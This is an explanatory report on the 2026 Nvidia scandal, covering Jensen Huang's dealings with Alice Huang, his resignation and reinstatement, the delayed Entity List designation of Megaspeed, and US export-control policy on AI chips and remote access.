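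Jensen Huang's House interview lasted twelve hours and left lawmakers of both parties dissatisfied. The Hitavada's *Didn’t believe Alice was a spy* (2026) reports that he repeatedly said he did not know or recall details of his interactions with Alice Huang, and describes him as displaying "willful blindness" to the potential threats. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that Jensen Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit". Jensen Huang may not have been free to answer every question. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who took part in the interview, said that Trump had sent him a notice the night before the interview that restricted what he could discuss. Meeks called this an apparent attempt at a cover-up.

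### Whether she obtained secrets from him

Officials say Alice Huang sent information to Beijing, but they have not said publicly what it was. It need not have included trade secrets, since a foreign intelligence service would also be interested in a chief executive's travel plans, his worries about competitors or his impressions of the president. As an executive at a large customer, she would also have had ordinary business reasons to know about delivery dates and upcoming products. No published account identifies a design, document or plan that reached China through her.

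CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the House panel he never provided her with confidential information. The Straits Times quotes slightly weaker wording from the statement: "I do not believe that I ever provided sensitive or confidential information." This leaves open the possibility that he disclosed something without noticing, though a careful lawyer would probably advise that phrasing in any case.

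In early November, Nvidia announced an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its trade secrets or US national security. The company made this statement before the investigation had produced any findings.

The government may know more than it has revealed. Its surveillance picked up Jensen Huang, so agencies may have records of some of what he told her. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump said on 23 November that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, and that his return to Nvidia posed no national security risk. It would have been rash to say this if officials had recordings of him giving away secrets.

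But Vice President JD Vance had worked to obtain such assurances, on security and criminal charges, because Nvidia's board needed them to reinstate Jensen Huang, according to the Times as relayed by Newsroom America. The assurance also leaves open whether Alice Huang learned something useful from him, even if he broke no law. Electronic surveillance can easily miss what two people say to each other in person.

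The ministry may have wanted chips more than secrets. The New York Times reports that the ministry has made acquiring high-end chips a priority, and a trusted customer could help with that without learning anything confidential. If so, the main concerns would be Megaspeed's orders and any favorable treatment it received because of the relationship. Jensen Huang told the House committees that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

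### Whether she influenced his lobbying

Jensen Huang personally lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China. According to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot*, he traveled with his wife to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, when the administration was considering a ban. He later negotiated an arrangement that gave the US government a 25 percent share of certain sales. NPR states that it is not known whether Alice Huang influenced him. The suspicion that she did is understandable, because looser controls would have suited both Beijing and Megaspeed's Chinese customers.

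Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain why Jensen Huang wanted to sell to China. It is a huge market, and any chief executive in his position would have wanted the same. Even Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of his harshest critics, put profit at the center of her case against him. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing him of having "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. To show that Alice Huang made a difference, investigators would need evidence that his position changed after she spoke to him or that he used arguments that came from her, and no such evidence is public.

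It would have been easier for her to get information from Jensen Huang than to influence him. He had regular access to the president while Washington was deciding which chips China could buy. If he talked about his work at all, she could have learned how those decisions were going, which would have been valuable to Beijing even if she never tried to change his mind.

### A criminal investigation without charges

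As of 7 December 2026, US authorities had announced no charges against Alice Huang, Kang Wei or Jensen Huang. The Justice Department is investigating Alice Huang for possible violations of foreign agent laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026). The network's sources said this inquiry is separate from the older export control investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone at Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026).

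Inquisitr reports that the FBI is considering two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the country as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Neither law requires prosecutors to prove that she obtained secrets, so the investigation bears mainly on the claim that she had intelligence contacts.

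Prosecuting her could still be difficult. Section 951 applies to people who act under a foreign government's direction or control, and the officials who briefed congressional staff had no evidence that the ministry directed her to begin the relationship. Prosecutors would also have to tie her to conduct in the United States, but most of her publicly known work took place in Asia. A classified session in Congress is planned for 10 December, according to the *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* transcript (Christopher, 2026).

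## How Jensen Huang came to resign

On 8 November 2026, ten days after the first report on Alice Huang, Nvidia's board declared its confidence in Jensen Huang, but on 11 November it accepted his resignation. Between those dates, The New York Times published more about what officials had told President Trump, but the news that mattered most for Jensen Huang's job was that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The Megaspeed affair brought on the crisis, but the immediate cause of his resignation was probably a breach of Nvidia's code of conduct.

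### Ten days of pressure

Jensen Huang first said that he had dealt with Alice Huang as he would with any business customer, but that account did not last long. On 5 November, three House committee chairmen requested a closed-door briefing for 18 November and gave him until 11 November to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). On 6 November, the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang.

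On Sunday 8 November he emailed Nvidia's employees, and the company published the text as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. He admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and apologized to his family and colleagues. He did not name Alice Huang. He wrote that he was "fully committed to NVIDIA", and the company said he would continue to lead it, according to ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026). Neither he nor Nvidia gave any public sign that he was about to leave.

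The email was less direct about national security. In it, Huang promised to cooperate with an investigation and professed his loyalty to the United States, but did not deny giving anything away. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, says he did deny compromising national security or Nvidia's secrets. In what Nvidia published that Sunday, the closest thing to a denial was the board's statement that it had "no reason to believe" either had happened.

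The board announced its investigation the same day. Nvidia said that a committee of independent directors would oversee it with help from outside lawyers. The board said it would investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It did not mention his conduct toward employees, although it promised to examine "all available information". It also said that it had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

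On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to investigate Jensen Huang. Nvidia announced this in a single sentence, in the name of the independent directors alone, and did not repeat the expression of confidence. The directors may have been starting to distance themselves from Huang, who was still on the board, or they may just as well have been showing ordinary caution at the start of an investigation.

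### The night of 11 November

On Wednesday 11 November the Times reported the relationship with the Nvidia executive, a vice president. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia was preparing to fire Jensen Huang, and the board met late into the night without announcing a decision, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most accounts date the resignation to Thursday 12 November because the public learned of it that morning. But Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a US company must file after a major event, shows that the board accepted it on 11 November, effective immediately. The Times had published its report that same day. The speed suggests that the directors either saw little to debate or already knew about the relationship. The filing does not show when Huang offered to resign.

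If the Journal was right, Jensen Huang resigned because the board would otherwise have dismissed him. Nvidia's own documents describe only a resignation.

### What Nvidia announced

Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and member of the board. In its announcement of 12 November, Nvidia praised his "immeasurable contributions" but gave no reason for his departure. It did not mention the two relationships, the investigation or Megaspeed. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the announcement also contained no quote from Huang.

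Little can be inferred from Nvidia's silence about why Huang resigned. US securities rules require a company to disclose that its chief executive has resigned, but not why. They do require an explanation when a director leaves because of a disagreement over how the company operates, so Nvidia presumably did not regard this as such a case. With several investigations under way, its lawyers would also have wanted to put as little as possible in writing.

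Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. She had run Nvidia's finances since 2013, after nearly 25 years in finance at companies including Cisco and Microsoft. She was the obvious choice because quarterly results were due in five days. The board began searching for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

Harvey Jones, a venture investor who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair. He had sat on the board since 1993, the year Huang co-founded Nvidia. The new position gave the board a leader other than the chief executive, though Jones had known Huang for decades. Huang kept about 3.6 percent of the company, according to Stanciuc, a stake worth roughly $145 billion at the time.

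### The code of conduct

Jensen Huang gave his own explanation for resigning at a company meeting on 24 November. He told employees that he had violated the code of conduct and said, "It is the reason why I submitted my resignation." He said he would have asked the same of them. Kabas (2026), in *TRANSCRIPT*, published his remarks from audio of the meeting. Huang described the code as a standard for how people at Nvidia treat one another, meant to keep the workplace safe. That description fits a relationship with a subordinate better than one with a customer.

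The order of events supports him. The board already knew about the reported intelligence operation and his admission of infidelity when it expressed confidence in him, and the New York Times places the resignation after its report on the subordinate. A relationship with an employee can also be enough for a chief executive to lose the job without any suspicion of spying. Intel's chief executive resigned over one in 2018, and McDonald's fired its chief executive over one in 2019.

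There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. A breach of workplace rules is much less damaging to him than a failure to protect national security, so he had a motive to emphasize it. He had also reportedly denied to the board that his dealings with Alice Huang were improper. After a second relationship came to light, directors who had believed him would have had good reason to wonder what else he had not told them. When the board later took him back, it made a point of saying it was satisfied with his "candor", which suggests his honesty had been one of its concerns.

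Huang probably would not have resigned without the Megaspeed affair. Reporters would have had less reason to look into his relationships, and the board might have dealt with a breach of the code in private. But his resignation is poor evidence that the board believed the spying allegations, or that anyone had found that he gave away secrets.

### The fall in Nvidia's value

Nvidia's shares closed at $166.19 on 12 November, down 4.3 percent on the day, according to EconoTimes, which cites CBS News. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reports that they fell by 12 to 14 percent at the open, then recovered to a loss of about 4 percent by midday. The loss was larger measured from Monday 9 November, the first trading day after Huang's email. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target*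 (2026) valued the company at $4.5 trillion that day. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so it was worth about $4 trillion at the close on 12 November, some $500 billion less than on Monday.

Stanciuc gives a larger loss, of roughly $600 billion, between the announcement of the investigation and the news of the resignation. Working back from the closing price, Nvidia was worth about $4.2 trillion at the end of 11 November, so a $600 billion loss by then implies a starting value near $4.8 trillion. The two sources agree if the $4.5 trillion figure already reflected Monday's fall, which one report put at more than 6 percent before the market opened. The total loss by the close on 12 November would then be nearer $800 billion. With either starting value, the shares lost more in the three trading days before the resignation was announced than on the day of the announcement.

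Nvidia reported its quarterly results on 17 November, for the first time without its founder as chief executive. The results apparently beat Wall Street's expectations, judging by Fortune coverage linked in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), but the shares fell sharply that week. Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia would do less to support the wider AI industry without Huang. The Commerce Department had also released the remote access rule the day before the results, which may explain part of the decline.

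### Twelve days later

Jones said on the earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. Many people in the industry disagreed. Elon Musk lobbied for Huang's return, and Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on 20 November that everyone in tech except the board thought it had made "a huge mistake".

Trump joined them. He had suggested that Nvidia consider taking Jensen Huang back, saying, "We have to protect our brilliant people." On Sunday 22 November, Orton reported, he posted that bringing Huang back would be best for both Nvidia and the country. The board was still refusing that day, but on Monday morning it announced that it had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three positions.

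Trump said he had "convinced" the board. He had an incentive to exaggerate, but his administration did have leverage. Nvidia said the board was confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that the return posed no national security risk. The board did not cite its own investigation, which was unfinished. The assurance also made Trump's reported inaction after two briefings on the relationship look less serious.

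Investors strongly favored the resignation. Nolan reports that Nvidia's shares were up roughly 34 percent by midday. Even if the earlier sell-off had cut the company's value to $3 trillion, the rise would have added about $1 trillion, more than Nvidia had lost by the day it announced the resignation. Dan Ives, an analyst who follows the company, said the board "knew it had no choice".

Jensen Huang gave employees a different explanation on 24 November. He said that a breach of the code is never acceptable, but that the company always weighs the facts and circumstances, and that the board had done so in his case. The board may have done so, but the breach was the same as it had been twelve days earlier, and the board had ruled out his return as recently as 17 November. Outside pressure probably influenced the board more than any new view of his conduct.

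Jensen Huang's return ended the search for a successor. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, and Jones stayed on as chair, a limit on Huang's authority that had not existed before the scandal. Nvidia also created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and began looking for its first chief compliance officer. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported that the original investigation would continue. Huang is therefore back on the board with the directors who are investigating him.

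The purpose of that investigation has become less clear. The board announced it as an inquiry into a foreign intelligence effort, which could be completed without tracing any chips. But on 23 November Trump described it as an inquiry into Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and urged the company to continue it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Nolan.

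## Why the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed

When Jensen Huang resigned, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, although the Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024. The department added the company only on 23 November 2026, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames Commerce for the delay. Anonymous insiders accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations into chip smuggling, which Lutnick's spokesman denies. Commerce could legally have acted earlier. A criminal investigation by the Justice Department may explain part of the delay, but probably not all of it.

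### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List. According to the listing rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the committee's members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department.) Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS publishes its decisions.

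Under the Export Administration Regulations, any committee member can propose a company, and a majority vote can add it. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. A member that disagrees with the result can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president.

The committee can blacklist a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not need proof of a crime, and the government need not warn the company or ask for public comment first.

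These rules make the long delay harder to understand. Bessent said that Treasury, State, War and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed. The Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, has no seat on the committee. If Treasury took part, then Treasury, State and War would have had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. If Treasury did not take part, State and War would have had only two of the four votes and needed Energy or Commerce to join them. Bessent did not mention Energy's position.

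So either the supporters lacked a majority or the matter never came to a vote. It could easily have stalled before a vote, because the 30 days begin only when the chair, Commerce, circulates a proposal. The supporters may also have agreed to wait, or never made a formal proposal. No vote on Megaspeed before November 2026 is publicly known.

### What a listing would have done to Megaspeed's supply

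Before the listing, Megaspeed could buy Nvidia's chips without a license. Sellers now need a license to supply the company with any item subject to US export rules, including ordinary servers, network equipment and spare parts as well as AI chips. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also applies to foreign companies that resell American goods.

By its own account, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. On 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments wrote in *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But that list bound only Nvidia. In July 2025, according to internal records that Reuters reviewed, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered $940 million of GB300 equipment from the server maker Aivres. Reuters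 could not establish whether Aivres delivered it. If BIS had listed Megaspeed and its subsidiary right after the June inspection in Singapore, Aivres would have needed a license that BIS would almost certainly have refused.

A listing in the summer of 2026 would have achieved less, because most of the large orders in the records date from 2024 and 2025, and a listing does not force a company to return chips it already has. It could still have stopped late deliveries and made repairs harder. It would also have warned business partners such as DayOne, which moved to end its contract only after the November listing.

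The November listing covers seven companies, including Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, its subsidiary Speedmatrix, its Thai unit and its customer Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary. By naming the affiliates, BIS made it harder for Megaspeed to keep buying through another company in the group. BIS said it acted "because of the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred.

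### "Commerce has the pen"

Bessent made his complaint on CNBC on 13 November, the day after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation. He said the other agencies had favored a listing "for months", "but Commerce has the pen". *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Bessent told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes", and that Commerce did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

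Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took Bessent to mean that only Commerce had the power to restrict the company. Formally, this is wrong, because the committee can outvote Commerce. But Commerce circulates the proposals and publishes the results, which gives it more control than its single vote suggests, so "the pen" is a fair description of its role.

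Bessent's claim deserves some weight because he knows Treasury's position firsthand and because criticizing a colleague on television is politically risky for a cabinet secretary. But he gave no dates, and "for months" could mean since the summer of 2026 or since the inspection a year earlier. He also spoke when the administration was under pressure to explain itself, and he placed the blame outside his own department. According to the Taiwanese news story *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), the Financial Times and other outlets had also reported on the delay, but their sources may have been the same officials.

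The dispute had started in private. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported for Axios on 11 November that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the White House. This happened the week before, according to Raw Story's *Lutnick left stammering after Bessent ambush in Situation Room over spy scandal* (2026). Because The New York Times had already published its first story on Alice Huang by then, the confrontation shows that Bessent was unhappy once the scandal was public, but not that he had pressed Lutnick earlier.

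Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Bessent said on CNBC he was frustrated because Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s". This seems to conflict with the administration's policy, since Trump had already allowed sales to China of the H200, which has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed. Bessent may have been comparing only speed. Even so, the policy was less clear to Commerce than he implied, because it allowed some sales of advanced chips to China.

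### The government's account of the investigation

Lutnick's department answered its critics mainly through the joint statement with the Justice Department. The two departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", and gave this sequence:

- **2024:** Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, and opened an investigation into Megaspeed.
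- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore.
- **Afterward:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

In their statement, the departments praised the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick but did not mention the Entity List. The statement is a fairly good reply to the charge that Commerce ignored Megaspeed, but it does not answer Bessent's complaint. It also makes that complaint more serious in one respect, because it shows that Commerce had suspected Megaspeed for at least 22 months before listing it.

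The criminal investigation is the best innocent explanation for the delay. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back to avoid alerting suspects or revealing evidence, and they might well have opposed a public listing for the same reasons.

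Secrecy mattered less after June 2025, however. BIS agents had visited Megaspeed, so the company knew that BIS was interested in it, and Nvidia had cut it off. The criminal investigation was also still open when BIS listed Megaspeed. Prosecutors may have dropped an objection by then, but neither department has said publicly that there was one.

Another possible reason is trade with China, since a listing would have hurt a supplier to Alibaba. But Bessent says that Treasury and the Trade Representative, which have led the trade talks with Beijing, both supported a listing. If so, they presumably thought the talks could survive it, which makes trade a weaker explanation for Commerce's hesitation unless the president saw the risk differently.

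### Nvidia's general counsel and the head of BIS

The least flattering explanation is that Commerce's leaders were too close to Nvidia. It rests mostly on reports about Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS.

Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) compiles several of these reports. According to Bloomberg, Teter called Kessler in the summer of 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. (Singapore's account is that police interviewed her and kept her passport.) In the weeks after the call, BIS staff had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler. In August, according to the Times, Teter emailed the agents working on the Megaspeed case and said Kessler had given him permission to contact them.

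Nvidia says Teter did not know about Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang when he made the call. A company's top lawyer also has ordinary reasons to be in touch with BIS. Investigators had asked Nvidia for records in May, and that summer the company was seeking permission to sell chips in China. With so much under way, Kessler might have wanted to see every request himself.

The email is harder to explain as routine. Nvidia's sales records were evidence in the case, so its lawyer had an interest in what the agents were finding. Citing their boss's permission could have put pressure on the agents, even if nobody intended it.

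According to another Taiwanese report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the Times reported on 9 November that Commerce halted its investigation and handed it to the Justice Department because of Teter's approach. Commerce officials replied that the senior officials concerned had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

This version and the government's could both be true. The Justice Department may have asked Commerce to pause because someone feared that contact with Nvidia would taint the case. The joint statement doesn't date the handover, so it is unclear whether the email came first. If it did, the handover may have protected the investigation, and the harm would be the lost time.

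None of this directly concerns the Entity List. Investigators look for evidence that someone broke the law, while the committee judges risk, and the two jobs are done mostly by different officials. But Kessler oversees both, and staff who had to clear every request about Nvidia with him may have been slow to propose blacklisting one of the company's largest customers in the region.

### "Cases died inside Commerce"

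On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) extended the accusation well beyond Megaspeed. Its sources were four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement work. Those quoted include a former official, a Commerce official and a former law enforcement official.

They alleged that Lutnick and others had interfered in investigations of suspicious exports of Nvidia chips in 2025. Dozens of cases "ground virtually to a halt", according to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," the former official said, adding that staff lacked the power to enforce the law fully. Investigators grew so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI.

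According to Raw Story's summary, one source counted "50 or 60 investigations" that involved Nvidia chips and other companies, and said they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. Another said investigations of some high-volume exporters "just went away". A source also said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day.

The only case identified by name involves Supermicro, the California server maker from which Singapore's police also sought information. The former law enforcement official said that the case began at Commerce and that investigators would not normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up". The Justice Department later charged a Supermicro co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. He denies the charges.

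A spokesman for Lutnick rejected the accusation of interference as "completely false". CBS received no reply from Nvidia.

The Supermicro case is the strongest part of the official's account because its outcome is public. If Commerce's leaders held it back, they held back a case that prosecutors later thought worth bringing. But the charges do not show why investigators went to the FBI. They could have had ordinary reasons, since Commerce agents cannot prosecute anyone and large criminal cases often involve several agencies. The claim that they did it to get around their bosses depends on the official's word.

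The rest is harder to judge. The number of cases comes from a single person, and agencies close many investigations for lack of evidence. Cases ended after meetings with Nvidia, but the meetings may not have been the reason. Still, several insiders gave similar accounts, which fit what Bloomberg and the Times had reported about Kessler. The claims probably have some basis, though frustrated investigators may see interference in what their managers consider setting priorities.

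Commerce and Justice had defended their record in the joint statement two weeks earlier. They wrote that under Trump, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, and Commerce's penalties across all export control cases had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. These figures show that enforcement continued, but they do not contradict the insiders, who say that some cases survived because the FBI took them up. The departments do not say how many investigations Commerce opened or closed, which is the figure needed to test the allegation. The penalty figure covers every kind of export, and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase.

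### Lutnick's testimony

Congress is now trying to find out who was responsible. The intelligence committees have requested the classified memo of 30 March 2026 about Alice Huang, which is also relevant to the listing. If Lutnick was among the senior officials who received it that spring, he knew of a possible link between Megaspeed's former head and Chinese intelligence about eight months before BIS acted.

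The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, is examining whether US export control decisions helped China obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Not Expected to Appear at Dec. 10 Senate Banking Hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has separately challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed.

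The date and format of Lutnick's appearance before the committee have changed several times. On 13 November, the day of Bessent's interview, a US official told CBS News that Lutnick had agreed to testify on 10 December (*Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*, 2026). On 1 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, announced that Lutnick planned to back out, and called this "troubling and potentially telling". Scott is a Republican, so he had little partisan reason to embarrass a member of Trump's cabinet.

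The next day Lutnick agreed to a sworn interview on 17 December, but in private. Political Wire's *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that he was struggling to quell criticism of his withdrawal. *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the closed format drew more criticism. On 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on 17 December and had committed to answering the committee's questions. The hearing is still set for that date and is separate from the classified session planned for 10 December.

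Lutnick's reluctance is weak evidence that he has something to hide. Lawyers commonly advise officials not to testify while a criminal investigation is open, and he can still decline to discuss the Megaspeed case for that reason. He would find it harder to cite the investigation as a reason not to say whether and when the other agencies formally proposed a listing, and whether Commerce circulated the proposal.

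Senators may get better answers to those questions from documents than from his testimony. Scott ordered Commerce to keep all records and communications about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, so the department cannot lawfully discard them. The committee would still have to request or subpoena them before senators could compare them with the testimony.

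## US policy on remote access before the scandal

The United States had no general control on remote access to AI chips when the scandal broke on 29 October 2026. Even if it had blacklisted Megaspeed earlier, other suppliers could still have rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have limited such rentals indirectly, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. A bill on remote access had passed the House and was waiting in the Senate. By late August, officials were also drafting a new rule.

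### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Its official title is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer was. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

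- **Eighteen allies**, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restrictions.
- **China and other arms-embargoed countries** remained under the existing strict controls.
- **Everywhere else**, including Singapore and Malaysia, came under a new system of licenses and quotas.

A data center company in the last group could have bought chips with up to 26.9 million points of total processing performance each year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. To buy more, it would have needed a license, and BIS would have considered the amount of computing power and the security measures the company agreed to. It could instead have filed an extensive application to become a "validated end user", a status that would have let it buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. Cloud companies from the United States and the allied countries could have sought a broader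 approval if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those countries and less than 7 percent in any other single country.

These limits would have restricted Megaspeed's purchases. In July 2025, two months after the compliance date, its Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 units of GB300 equipment, which were probably full racks. Each rack scores about 2.9 million points at 16-bit speeds, so the annual allowance would have covered nine. BIS would have had to approve the company before it could receive the rest. Chips that Megaspeed had already received would have been exempt.

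The rule did not forbid data centers from renting chips to Chinese customers, though BIS could presumably have refused a license to a data center that planned to do so, or set conditions on whom it served. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those trained on rented chips. American cloud companies were supposed to look more closely when certain foreign customers trained such models. But the rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release many of their best models with open weights.

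### Why the Trump administration abandoned it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR. Chip and AI executives had complained that the rule would hold back development, and European officials feared losing access to chips. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen allies.

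BIS promised a replacement but did not produce one for eighteen months. In March 2026 the Commerce Department proposed a tiered licensing plan, then withdrew it just over a week later after the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

Meanwhile, BIS refused to enforce the old rule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, issued a decision on that refusal. The law firm Pillsbury, discussing the decision, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule by the middle of 2026, according to a review by another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026). It did so in the November rule.

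### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The decision not to enforce the rule also created doubt about an older restriction. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule added a license requirement for nearly every foreign buyer, including these subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the newer requirement, some exporters were unsure whether the older one still applied. The doubt concerned the most powerful class of chips, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On the loosest reading, an exporter needed a license to sell a weaker chip to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but not to sell it Nvidia's best.

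BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on Sunday 31 May 2026. It confirmed that exporters still had to check where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, not only where the buyer was. The law firm Baker McKenzie attributes the guidance to questions from industry. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had also circulated in Washington.

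Officials and critics disagreed about whether a loophole had existed. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had created a potential loophole in May 2025, and cited an industry source who estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips through it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it "a HUGE problem" and said that Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips in large numbers. However, a BIS spokesperson told reporters that the license requirement had been in place since 2023.

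BIS probably has the better legal argument. More than four months before the guidance, in its January rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026), it had already written that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But exporters often act on what they think officials will enforce, and BIS had left that unclear for a year.

The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips is harder to accept. It comes from one anonymous person, and an Nvidia official told Reuters that the department had already sent the company a letter about the requirement. The date of the letter is not public, but if Nvidia received it early and obeyed it, most of the chips would have had to come through server makers or resellers, or from a competitor such as AMD.

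The guidance applied mainly to future sales. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* points out that BIS did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips.

### Owners with no Chinese parent

None of this affected a non-Chinese company with Chinese customers. The headquarters test that BIS enforced under the guidance applied to whoever received the chip, and a rental customer receives no chip. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS was still not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's newer requirements, which depended on the chip's destination. So a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent passed the headquarters test, and BIS was not enforcing the requirement based on its location.

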